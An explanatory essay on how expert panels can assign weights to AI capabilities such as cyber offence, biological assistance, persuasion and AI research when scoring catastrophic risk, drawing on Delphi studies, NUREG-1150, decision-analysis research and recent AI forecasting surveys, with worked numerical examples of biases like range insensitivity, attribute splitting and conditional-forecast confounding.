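# Using expert panels to weight AI capabilities by catastrophic risk

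## What a risk weight is and why experts are asked for it

AI developers and government institutes test advanced AI systems one capability at a time. A capability here is a kind of task, such as finding flaws in software, helping someone grow a pathogen, doing AI research or changing people's minds. Each standard test, or benchmark, gives a score for one capability. To combine these scores into a single figure for how dangerous a system is, someone must decide how much each capability counts. The share of the combined score given to a capability is its risk weight. AI catastrophes are too rare to calculate these weights from data, so researchers have asked panels of experts for them, using methods from Cold War military planning and nuclear safety.

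### The combined score

The simplest combined score is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the system's score on capability $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that capability. The weights add up to 1. An invented case with two models and two capabilities shows how much depends on them:

| | Cyber offence | AI research | S with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | S with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
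| Model A | 80 | 30 | 65 | 45 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 56 | 64 |

With most of the weight on cyber offence, model A comes out as the more dangerous; with most of it on AI research, model B does. The order flips where 80w + 30(1 − w) = 50w + 70(1 − w), which puts the cyber weight w at 4/7, or about 0.57. One panel could settle on 0.55 and another on 0.60, a difference most people would shrug at, and the two panels would rank the models in opposite orders. (If one model scored higher on both tests, no positive weights could reverse the ranking. Weights decide the order only when the models have different strengths.)

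Giving every capability the same weight puts model B ahead, 60 to 55, but it still requires judging that going from the bottom to the top of one test adds exactly as much danger as going from the bottom to the top of the other.

### What the number should mean

A risk weight should represent the expected catastrophic harm added when one capability rises from a stated low level to a stated high level while the others stay fixed. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If $\Delta_i$ is the expected harm added by capability $i$, its weight is $\Delta_i$ divided by the sum of all the $\Delta$s. Defining a weight as "importance" would be too vague, because people asked how important cyber offence is may be thinking of how often attacks happen, how bad the worst one could be, or how little anyone is doing about it.

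A capability's weight depends on the range stated for it. Suppose that taking cyber offence from the bottom to the top of its range adds 40 expected deaths a year, and that doing the same for AI research adds 60. The weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose the organisers end the cyber range halfway up, where only 20 of those deaths have been added. The cyber weight drops to 20/80, or 0.25, even though the experts' views on cyberattacks haven't changed. Decision analysts call a weight set by this kind of comparison a swing weight.

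*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats expected harm as the product of three things: how often someone sets off a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much damage follows if it does. For example, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyber scenario in which a criminal group sends tailored phishing messages to staff at a large listed company, installs malware, works its way through the network to administrator rights, and then steals or extorts money. The model has six components: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, three probabilities of success along the way, and the damage per successful attack.

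In an invented example, ten groups each make five attempts a year. The phishing works half the time, the malware a quarter of the time, and the final stage 40% of the time, so each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If a success costs the victim $20 million, the 50 attempts produce an expected 2.5 successes and $50 million of damage a year. An AI system that raises the malware's success rate from 25% to 50% doubles the expected damage to $100 million. A system that instead makes phishing and intrusion easy enough for twenty groups to try, rather than ten, also doubles it. A system that does both raises it to $200 million, an increase of $150 million, although each ability alone adds only $50 million.

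A weighted sum cannot reproduce that last figure, because it assumes that each capability adds the same amount regardless of the levels of the others. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note more generally that a capability may be of no concern alone but become concerning in combination with another. The weighted score is therefore an approximation, probably tolerable over narrow ranges of capability and poor over wide ones, and a weight means little unless the levels of the other capabilities are given with it.

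None of these invented losses would count as a catastrophe. A study's catastrophe threshold, the size of harm above which it counts an event as catastrophic, also has to be fixed beforehand. Studies set different thresholds, some in dollars and others in deaths, and the choice may well affect the weights. For example, cyber offence could account for a large share of the risk of billion-dollar losses but a much smaller share of the risk of a million deaths. The threshold determines which harms are counted, and is easy to confuse with a limit on how often a harm may occur. US aviation rules, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite as a model of a quantified standard, set a frequency limit by requiring failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

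### Why records and test scores do not supply it

An analyst can estimate the expected harm from car crashes or house fires using past cases, but the record of rare catastrophes hardly constrains the estimate. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Such a decade would be unsurprising whether the yearly risk was 1% or 10%. This limit also applies only to the total risk, so it doesn't show how to divide that risk among cyber offence, biology and other areas. And it would be based on a decade when AI systems were weaker than the ones analysts now want to score.

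Murray, Papadatos and colleagues add that some risks, most obviously the loss of human control over an AI system, have no precedent by definition, while AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapon design have precedents but differ from them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues likewise found little data on actual harm traceable to AI. They make one partial exception, for biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit helps rule out wildly high estimates but still allows a very wide range of weights.

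Benchmark scores, by contrast, are plentiful, but they measure capabilities, which, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues write, "are only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". Their example is the document OpenAI published with its o1 model, which reports many measurements of biological capability but doesn't translate any of them into real-world harm. When they wrote in early 2025, no cybersecurity benchmark connected its scores to a concrete threat either, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself. Estimating harm from a score requires knowing who would use the system, against whom and how, and whether lack of the tested skill was what had held attackers back. Scores from different benchmarks also have no common unit, so ten points on a cyber test can't be equated with ten points on a biology test.

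Setting the weight therefore requires an estimate of uplift, the difference that access to an AI system makes to someone's chance of success or to the overall risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues expect controlled experiments and more realistic tests to provide more of these estimates in time, but they argue that early risk models must rely heavily on experts until then.

### Judgments that can be right or wrong

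An expert contributes a probability judgment, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is under stated conditions, preferably with a range to show how unsure the expert is. A number is more useful than a word like "significant" because later events can show that it was wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses then show no effect, something in the model clearly needs fixing.

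Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Poor calibration is a bad sign, but good calibration is not enough, since a forecaster who always gives the long-run average is well calibrated but uninformative. Calibration can be measured only on questions whose answers eventually become known, and most questions about catastrophe are not like that. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, distinguish forecasts, which can be checked against what happens, from quantities such as the chance that an attacker with given abilities defeats a given defence. A single successful attack is compatible with almost any value of that chance. Organisers therefore have to test people on questions whose answers can be checked and hope that the skill carries over.

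That is one reason some panels include superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their record of accurate forecasts. They usually know less about viruses than a virologist does, but they have more practice at turning what they know into a probability. Studies can also divide the work between forecasters and subject specialists. In the cyber study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, professional forecasters had supplied the starting probability that criminals succeed in creating malware without AI, and security specialists then judged how far AI would shift it.

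### From bombing requirements to reactors

Structured expert elicitation means getting such numbers from selected experts by a fixed procedure. Its best-known form, the Delphi method, comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes how Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

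Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, sought the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. But seven people can agree on a wrong number, and nobody could check the one this group produced. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the method on questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. He identified three features of the method: anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary in place of a negotiated agreement. These were meant to counter the problems of face-to-face discussion, in which the most talkative person sways the group, much of the talk is irrelevant, and people give way to the majority. More often than not, the group's median moved closer to the truth after anonymous feedback. In one direct comparison, the questionnaire groups were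 more accurate than the discussion groups on 13 of 20 questions, which Dalkey admitted was not statistically significant on its own. He tested students on almanac questions, which is quite different from asking specialists to judge an event that has never happened.

Dalkey also divided the inputs to a decision into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has next to none, and a broad middle area he called opinion. Delphi was meant for opinion, and he found it hard to say what use a decision-maker would have for refined speculation. Risk weights probably fall at different points on this scale for different capabilities, since criminals already attack computers every day but no AI system has yet escaped human control for good.

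Sackman (1974), also at RAND, was harsher. In *Delphi Assessment*, he concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that properly designed questionnaires should replace it. He objected partly that Delphi presented the opinions of an ill-defined group as if they were measurements.

Expert elicitation uses experts' opinions to estimate some quantity in the world. The organisers choose people for what they know, give them all the same evidence, ask for their reasons and uncertainty, and let them revise their answers. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes it as a cross between a poll and a conference. A poll, however, measures what a population thinks, so its sample has to be representative and a 60–40 split is itself the finding. In an elicitation, a 60–40 split means that somebody is wrong or that the experts have read the question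 in two ways.

Nuclear engineers had to estimate risks without accident records well before AI researchers did. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), published in 1990, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American power plants, using models in which many quantities had "little or no experiential data" behind them. The commission's analysts convened seven panels of 3 to 10 experts from industry, universities and the regulator's own circle, and trained them to resist overconfidence, partly with practice questions whose answers were known. After one to four months of preparation, the panellists discussed their methods together but gave their probabilities in private to avoid influencing each other. The analysts weighted every expert equally. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, trace the insistence on diverse experts,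 training and full documentation to criticisms of earlier work. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* credits the new process with making possible a comprehensive uncertainty analysis, which the regulator's 1975 reactor study had lacked. Joint European and American work in the 1990s turned the practice into a manual, *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999).

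NUREG-1150 contains something close to risk weights. The analysts divided each plant's average risk into the fractions contributed by each type of accident. They warned that these fractions, especially the small ones, varied somewhat with the random sampling in the computation, and that another way of calculating them gave somewhat different results. They also advised caution about any estimated risk at or below one in ten million per reactor-year, because events outside the study could matter more at that level.

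But the experts on those panels judged only narrower things, such as the pressure at which a containment building fails, and a model of the plant converted their answers into those fractions. An AI panel that has to say directly how much of the danger comes from cyber offence faces a much larger question, and it has no comparable model for calculating the answer from narrower judgments.

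## Choosing the question that experts answer

Few experts already have a risk weight in mind, so panel organisers have to ask an easier question and derive the weight from the answers. Only some question formats allow this.

| Format | Sample question | What it yields | Use as a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | How important is cyber offence to catastrophic risk, from 1 to 5? | A position on a scale without a unit | None |
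| Dividing 100 points | Divide 100 points among these capabilities | Shares that add up to 100 | Only if the points stand for stated changes in capability |
| Pairwise or best-worst choice | Which of these two worries you more? Which of these five worries you most, and which least? | A ranking | Gives the order, not the sizes |
| Distribution over severity levels | How likely is each of these five levels of harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks by 2031? | A probability for each level | Only with a second distribution to compare it with |
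| Conditional forecast | How likely is an epidemic with 100,000 deaths in 2028? How likely is it if AI can guide novices through growing a virus? | The risk with and without the capability | Yes, after several corrections |
| Swing weighting | All capabilities are low. Raising which one would add the most expected deaths? How much would each of the others add by comparison? | Ratios of added harm | Yes |

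### Why "how important is cyber?" has no usable answer

Importance ratings and points are quick to collect and already look like weights. But a weight holds only for a stated range of capability, and someone who calls cyber offence "very important" hasn't said which range they had in mind. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, conclude that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They quote the 1976 textbook by Keeney and Raiffa, a founding work of decision analysis, in which the decision-maker imagines every attribute at its worst level and chooses which ones to improve. They also quote Ward Edwards, who had devised SMART, a popular rating technique that skipped this step. In 1994 he and Barron wrote that ignoring the range made it "not intellectually acceptable".

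In a hypothetical example, a cyber test and a biology test have 100 tasks each, and a panel rates the two capabilities equally important. Model A solves 30 cyber tasks and 40 biology tasks, while model B solves 20 and 60. With equal weights, B is rated more dangerous, by 40 points to 35. The cyber test's maintainers then drop 60 tasks that neither model can solve, which raises A's cyber score to 75% and B's to 50%. With the same weights, A now leads by 57.5 to 55, although neither model has changed. If every cyber task represents the same amount of added harm, the shorter test covers only 40% of the harm that the old one did, so the weights should have changed to 0.29 for cyber and 0.71 for biology. With those weights, B still leads, by 57 to 50.

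*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) describes two experiments in which people who rated importance directly did not make this correction. Their weights stayed the same when the range changed. Swing weights did respond to the range, as did trade-off weights, for which people state how much of one thing they would give up to get more of another. Both changed less than the theory requires, so even a well-run swing exercise probably still reflects, in part, how important people consider each attribute regardless of its range.

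Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise analysts to avoid direct assessments of importance entirely, such as dividing 100 points. This seems slightly too strict, since dividing points does no harm if the points stand for stated ranges. Parnell and Trainor have groups divide 100 points, but only after carefully explaining swings to them. Members with outlying votes then give their reasons, and the group votes again until it agrees on an order. Further votes within that order supply the numbers. Even with this procedure, Parnell and Trainor found that students who claimed to understand swing weights went back to judging plain importance on the measures they thought they knew well. A cyber specialist judging cyber offence is presumably at least as prone to this.

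### What choices and severity scales leave out

Choosing the more harmful of two capabilities is easier than rating each one. Statistical models can convert the share of comparisons that each capability wins into a score, but the score reflects how consistently people pick one capability over another, which may have little to do with how much more harm it does. If every expert believed that biological assistance adds 11 expected deaths and cyber offence adds 10, they would all pick biological assistance, just as they would if the numbers were 1,000 and 10.

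Edwards and Barron's later technique turns a ranking into weights by averaging all the sets of weights that fit it. For three capabilities, the weights are always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. This is a reasonable stopgap when experts will rank capabilities but refuse to give numbers, though the weights are the same whether two capabilities are nearly tied or differ a hundredfold.

Asking experts to choose their top concerns can also reveal worries that a definition of harm leaves out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, asked participants to name their top three concerns and to rate the severity of risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. The two questions also differed in who answered about each risk, since everyone chose concerns from the full list of 24 risks but rated severity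 only in their own fields.

For severity, each of these experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The resulting probability distribution separates a likely small harm from an unlikely huge one, but averaging the level numbers loses this distinction. "Substantial" harm, level 3, meant 1 to 99 casualties, and "catastrophic" harm, level 5, meant more than a million deaths. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm averages 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. In the results, false information and the category of weapons and cyberattacks had nearly the same mean severity, 3.44 and 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe were 12.8% and 21%.

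People also tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call the equalizing bias. Someone who starts with 20 points on each of five levels and then adjusts too little will leave too many points on catastrophe. This may partly explain why the panel of Saeri and colleagues put at least 5% on catastrophe within five years for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, even in a scenario with pragmatic precautions.

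Even a perfect distribution would describe the whole risk from, say, AI-enabled cyberattacks. Weighting a capability requires the difference between two distributions, one with the capability at its low level and one with it at its high level. Saeri and colleagues collected two distributions for each risk, but they varied the precautions rather than the capability, so the difference measures the effect precautions would have.

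### From three judgments to three weights

Swing weighting goes straight for the difference. Take an invented panel that counts deaths in 2028 from events that kill at least 100,000 people, on the assumption that AI companies keep their present safeguards. The organisers describe two levels of each capability:

| Capability | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps a trained attacker find known flaws | Breaks into a defended power grid without human help |
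| Biological assistance | Adds nothing to a web search | Enables half of novices to grow an influenza virus |
| Persuasion | Writes an average campaign leaflet | Outdoes professional campaigners in millions of conversations at once |

An expert starts with all three at the low level and may raise only one. She thinks that raising biological assistance would add the most expected deaths, so it gets 100 points. Raising cyber offence instead would add 40% as many, which makes 40 points, and she gives persuasion 10. The organisers now check her numbers against each other. Does the cyber swing really add four times as many deaths as the persuasion swing? On reflection she says twice as many, and persuasion goes up to 20. The points total 160, and dividing by the total gives the weights:

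$$w_{\text{bio}} = \frac{100}{160} = 0.625, \qquad w_{\text{cyber}} = \frac{40}{160} = 0.25, \qquad w_{\text{persuasion}} = \frac{20}{160} = 0.125$$

Without the check, persuasion would have had 10/150, or about 0.07. One follow-up question nearly doubled it.

The levels describe what people can do with a system rather than its test scores. A test score is a proxy for the ability to do harm, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people give a proxy more weight than they give the thing it stands for. They recommend asking for weights only on the thing itself and modelling its link to the proxy. For AI, that means estimating separately which level a given score corresponds to. The link is rarely one to one because, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out, a benchmark may indicate several capabilities. A single good result could move a system up in two of the three ranges.

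The expert in this example didn't have to say how many deaths she expected, which makes her task easier but also means that no later event can show she was wrong.

### Conditional forecasts and their traps

A conditional forecast, a probability given a stated condition, does expose the expert to correction. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes, experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first as things stood and then on the assumption that a test in early 2026 had shown AI to have a particular capability. The median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% for some of the capabilities. To get a weight from such answers, an analyst multiplies the rise by the severity and divides by the total:

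$$w_i = \frac{(P_i - P_0)\,H_i}{\sum_j (P_j - P_0)\,H_j}$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance of a catastrophe if capability $i$ reaches a stated level $L$, $P_0$ is the baseline chance, and $H_i$ is the average harm of the additional catastrophes. Suppose that biological assistance raises the chance by 1 percentage point and the additional catastrophes kill 3 million people on average. That comes to 30,000 expected deaths. Cyber offence raises the chance by 2 points, but with an average of 500,000 deaths it adds only 10,000. The weights are 0.75 for biology and 0.25 for cyber, although cyber adds twice as many catastrophes. (If a capability would also make the catastrophes that were coming anyway more deadly, the analyst has to compare expected deaths with and without it, because the formula misses that part.)

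The baseline $P_0$ should be the risk if the capability stays at its low level. An ordinary forecast already allows for the possibility that the capability will arrive, so using it as the baseline would give the smallest weights to the capabilities that experts most expect. Suppose an expert thinks that a capability adds a full point to the risk. If she had given it a 10% chance of arriving, its arrival raises her forecast by 0.9 points, but if she had given it a 90% chance, the rise is only 0.1. Expectations can also change quickly. Most participants in the biorisk survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but within months the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did.

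A harder problem is that learning about one capability is evidence about the others. Suppose that biological assistance at level $L$ adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe and that persuasion adds nothing. An expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI already has the biological capability. If she learns that AI has reached the persuasion level, she infers that AI has advanced faster than she thought and raises the 20% to 70%. Her forecast of catastrophe then rises by 50% of 2 points, or 1 point. If she instead learns that AI has the biological capability, her 20% rises to 100% and her forecast rises by 80% of 2 points, or 1.6 points. With equal severity, persuasion gets 1/2.6 of the weight, or 38%, even though it adds no risk.

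In the biorisk survey, several different capabilities raised the median estimate by similar amounts. Each capability may really add about 1.2 points, or the experts may have taken each as a sign of the same general progress. The medians are consistent with both explanations.

The remedy is to fix the other capabilities in the question, so that AI reaches level $L$ in biology and everything else stays at the levels listed. Organisers can score a plain conditional forecast if its condition comes true, but they are unlikely to be able to score this version, because one capability will probably not change in a year when all the others stay the same. The question may also describe an odd system, brilliant at virology and mediocre at chemistry, and experts may assume without saying so that it has the other abilities they think must come with its skill in virology. Asking both versions would at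 least show how much of the rise comes from inference about other capabilities.

The median change in experts' estimates can also differ from the change in their median estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak before and after they learned the result of a trial in which chatbots had failed to help novices in the laboratory. Of the 65 who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, so the median change was zero. Yet the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If these were estimates of risk with and without a capability, the median change would indicate no effect, while the change in the median would indicate that the capability changed the risk by a third. Since a weight concerns the change that each expert expects, the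 analyst should calculate each expert's change before combining the results.

The choice of $L$ matters as much here as the range does in swing weighting. Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Moving the high level from 25% to 50% therefore raises the added risk from 0.4 points to 1.0, though these are differences of medians and so only a rough guide. Safeguards matter even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to bypass their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Measured from a baseline of 0.3%, the added risk falls from 0.95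 points to 0.1. If the question doesn't mention safeguards, each expert will make their own assumptions about which ones are in place.

The weights also depend on the levels at which the other capabilities are held fixed, because capabilities interact. Suppose that persuasion alone adds 1,000 expected deaths and cyber offence alone adds 4,000, but that the two together add 15,000 because attackers can talk staff into letting them in. If the other capability starts low, the weights are 0.2 for persuasion and 0.8 for cyber. If it starts high, persuasion adds 11,000 and cyber 14,000, so the weights are 0.44 and 0.56. Averaging over both starting points gives 6,000 for persuasion and 9,000 for cyber, which add up to 15,000. This average is called the Shapley value in game theory, and it's a fair way to divide the total. But a score based on it would assign 9,000 expected deaths to a system that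 has only the cyber capability, when the true figure is 4,000. A panel that suspects strong interactions should estimate the risk of each combination.

### The hard case of AI research

AI research, such as writing training code or designing experiments, is dangerous mostly because it helps to build systems that may be better at cyberattacks, biology or evading human control. If the panel follows the rule strictly and holds every other capability at its low level, the swing in AI research adds almost no risk and its weight is close to zero. If the panel lets the other capabilities rise, it can count the same deaths twice, once under AI research and once under the capabilities that cause them.

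Suppose an expert expects AI-enabled cyberattacks to kill 100,000 people by 2031, with 40,000 of those deaths due to successor systems that wouldn't exist without automated AI research. She counts all 100,000 when asked about cyber offence, and counts the 40,000 again when asked about AI research. The total is then 140,000, and AI research gets a weight of 0.29. If she counted each death once, with 60,000 assigned to cyber offence and 40,000 to AI research, the weight for AI research would be 0.4. Double counting understates the importance of AI research in this example because it inflates the cyber figure.

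A workable rule is to assign harm according to which system is used to cause it. The weight for cyber offence covers attacks that people or the AI carry out with the system under test. The weight for AI research covers all the harm, by any route, from better systems that it helps to build within the time horizon. This counts each death once, but it makes the AI research question by far the hardest. The expert has to judge how much the system speeds up progress, who gets the results, whether rival developers would have reached the same point anyway, and how much of the faster research would go into defences. Some experts will have no basis for these estimates. In that case, it would be more honest to report AI research separately, as a measure of how soon the other scores are likely to rise, than to include it in the sum, although the result would no longer be a single figure.

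Existing lists of risks don't make this separation. The list that Saeri and colleagues used puts AI development in the same category, "dangerous capabilities", as deception, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence, so their results can't provide a separate weight for AI development. Weapons and cyberattacks also have their own category, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

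### How the list itself moves the weights

Even without overlaps, the weights depend on how finely the organisers divide the list. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight under several weighting techniques. The effect was somewhat smaller when the weights were derived from judgments of whole options than when people were asked about each attribute.

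*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that this happens because people start from equal weights and don't adjust far enough. An expert might believe that biology deserves a weight of 0.5. On a list of cyber, biology and persuasion, biology starts at 0.33, and if she adjusts only halfway, she gives it 0.42. If the organisers split biology into viruses, bacteria and toxins, those three entries start at a combined 0.6, and the same halfway adjustment leaves them at 0.55. The split has raised biology's weight by 0.13, although her view of what it deserves is the same.

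Asking in stages helps. If the expert first weights the three main capabilities and then divides biology's share among viruses, bacteria and toxins, biology's weight stays at 0.42 however many parts it has. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend this, along with asking for ratios instead of points. Asking in stages doesn't raise the weight to 0.5, because the expert is still drawn towards equal weights when weighting the three main capabilities.

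*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) describes an experiment in which splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it, and could change the ranking. A standard correction for the number of parts would therefore sometimes increase the error. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, found a related effect in choices between gambles. Splitting an event once raised the share of people choosing the option that did better in that event by about 19.5 percentage points, and further splits added less and less. If judgments of AI risk behave similarly, which is far from certain, whether a capability is split at all would matter more than the number of parts.

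When experts choose their top concerns from a list, splitting a category can lower its rank by dividing its votes. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks formed a single category and came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared reality (21.6%) were listed separately. A merged category for those two would probably have come first, unless roughly four in five of the experts who chose the loss of a shared reality had also chosen disinformation.

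### Threshold and time horizon

Changing the catastrophe threshold can reverse the ranking of two capabilities even when experts' beliefs stay the same. Suppose the cyber swing adds a 2% yearly chance of an event that kills 20,000 people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 2 million, while the biology swing adds 0.2% and 0.02% respectively. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, both kinds of event count, and cyber adds 600 expected deaths a year against 440 for biology. With a threshold of a million, only the larger events count, so biology adds 400 expected deaths against 200 for cyber, and cyber's weight drops from 0.58 to 0.33.

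Many thresholds can also be met by either deaths or financial losses, which matters most for capabilities that mainly cause financial losses. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which in effect equates one death with $100,000. Parry and colleagues used 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion, which equates one death with $10 million. An expensive cyberattack that kills few people therefore meets the first threshold far more easily than the second. Saeri and colleagues originally set their dollar figure at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap in their scale, so that a $50 billion loss was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

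An analyst has to convert forecasts to the same period before comparing them, since a yearly risk of 0.3% is about 1.5% over five years. Conversion isn't enough when a capability takes time to cause harm. A criminal can use a cyber tool on the day of its release, whereas AI research has to produce a better system before anyone can misuse it. Suppose that cyber offence adds 10,000 expected deaths in each of the next five years, and that AI research adds none in the first two years and then 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 in the following three. A panel with a two-year horizon would give AI research no weight, and one with a five-year horizon would give it two-thirds of the weight.

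## Choosing the panel and checking its track record

After setting the range, threshold and time horizon, the organisers have to choose the experts, and no single profession covers the whole question. Estimating how many more deaths would result from an increase in an AI system's biological assistance requires knowing what the system can do, what a novice could then do in a laboratory, whether anyone would try, and how far the disease would spread.

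### What each kind of panellist knows

A virologist knows where attempts to grow a virus usually fail, but may never have watched a beginner try it with a chatbot. An AI researcher has a fair idea of what next year's models will do, but often knows little about pathogens or power grids. Superforecasters have built their records mostly on questions that resolve fairly soon. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but many forecasts of catastrophe look decades ahead.

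In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected generalists with good track records to predict more accurately than specialists. They thought specialists too often predict events that fit their theories and are slow to notice when things turn out otherwise. But they expected specialists to be better at naming the early events worth watching. They gave even odds that mixed teams would outperform both groups.

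The Forecasting Research Institute mixes the groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts about AI over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the organisers approached the people policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult. This reduces the influence of volunteers with strong feelings, but it favours well-known people, who may not have thought hardest about a particular danger.

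### Who turns up, and what they answer

People who agree to spend months forecasting catastrophes are probably more worried about them than their colleagues are. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the institute recruited some experts through the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site where threats to humanity's survival are a common concern. The announcement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants to fill in a form about their views on such threats. Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the institute, acknowledges that the biorisk experts were unrepresentative and probably more worried than people at a typical health-security conference.

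A panel's average can differ greatly from its field's if specialists with one view are more willing to join. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, of whom 200 would give biological assistance a weight of 0.7 and 800 would give it 0.3. The field's average is 0.38. If half of the first group volunteer but only 5% of the second, the panel has 100 people from the first group and 40 from the second, and its average is 0.59. Doubling the panel by recruiting in the same way would leave this bias in place and make the organisers more confident in the wrong figure.

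A panelist who thinks every AI danger is ten times as likely as her colleagues do gives the same weights as they do, because the factor of ten cancels when she divides by the total. The weights change when panelists are especially worried about one danger, and recruiting through a biosecurity or AI safety network is likely to attract such people. XPT offers some reassurance. Its experts gave higher probabilities of disaster than its superforecasters, yet Williams reports that every group ranked biological threats below AI and nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe or extinction. But groups that agree on the order can still disagree on the ratios, which determine the weights.

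Asking people only about their own speciality, as Saeri and colleagues did for severity, creates a different bias. Suppose biological assistance and cyber offence add the same expected harm, but virologists overestimate the harm from biological assistance threefold while security specialists estimate the harm from cyber offence correctly. Biology then gets a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. If every panellist judged both capabilities, a panellist's habit of giving high numbers would cancel out, although virologists would have to guess about power grids. A reasonable compromise is for specialists to explain their field to the whole panel before everyone gives numbers for every capability.

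The effect of employers' interests is harder to trace. Staff at an AI company might play down a danger that could bring regulation, or exaggerate one that makes the product look powerful, and a biosecurity institute's funding depends partly on how seriously people take biosecurity. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of the grandest claims about AI come "with at least one eye on marketing". Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between experts from industry, universities, economics and policy, although the median expert expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. LEAP's questions were mostly about how fast AI would advance and what it would change. A company's interests might show more clearly if its staff had to compare the dangers of a capability it sells and one it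 doesn't.

### Panel size and training

NUREG-1150's panels had 3 to 10 members, whereas Saeri and colleagues had a panel of 272. If organisers draw panellists at random from a field, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the field's median answer. With seven panellists, that median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest answers 87.5% of the time. With 30, it lies between the 10th and 21st answers about 96% of the time, and with 100, it lies between the 40th and 61st about as often. Even those two answers can be far apart. When Parry and colleagues first asked 77 people for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

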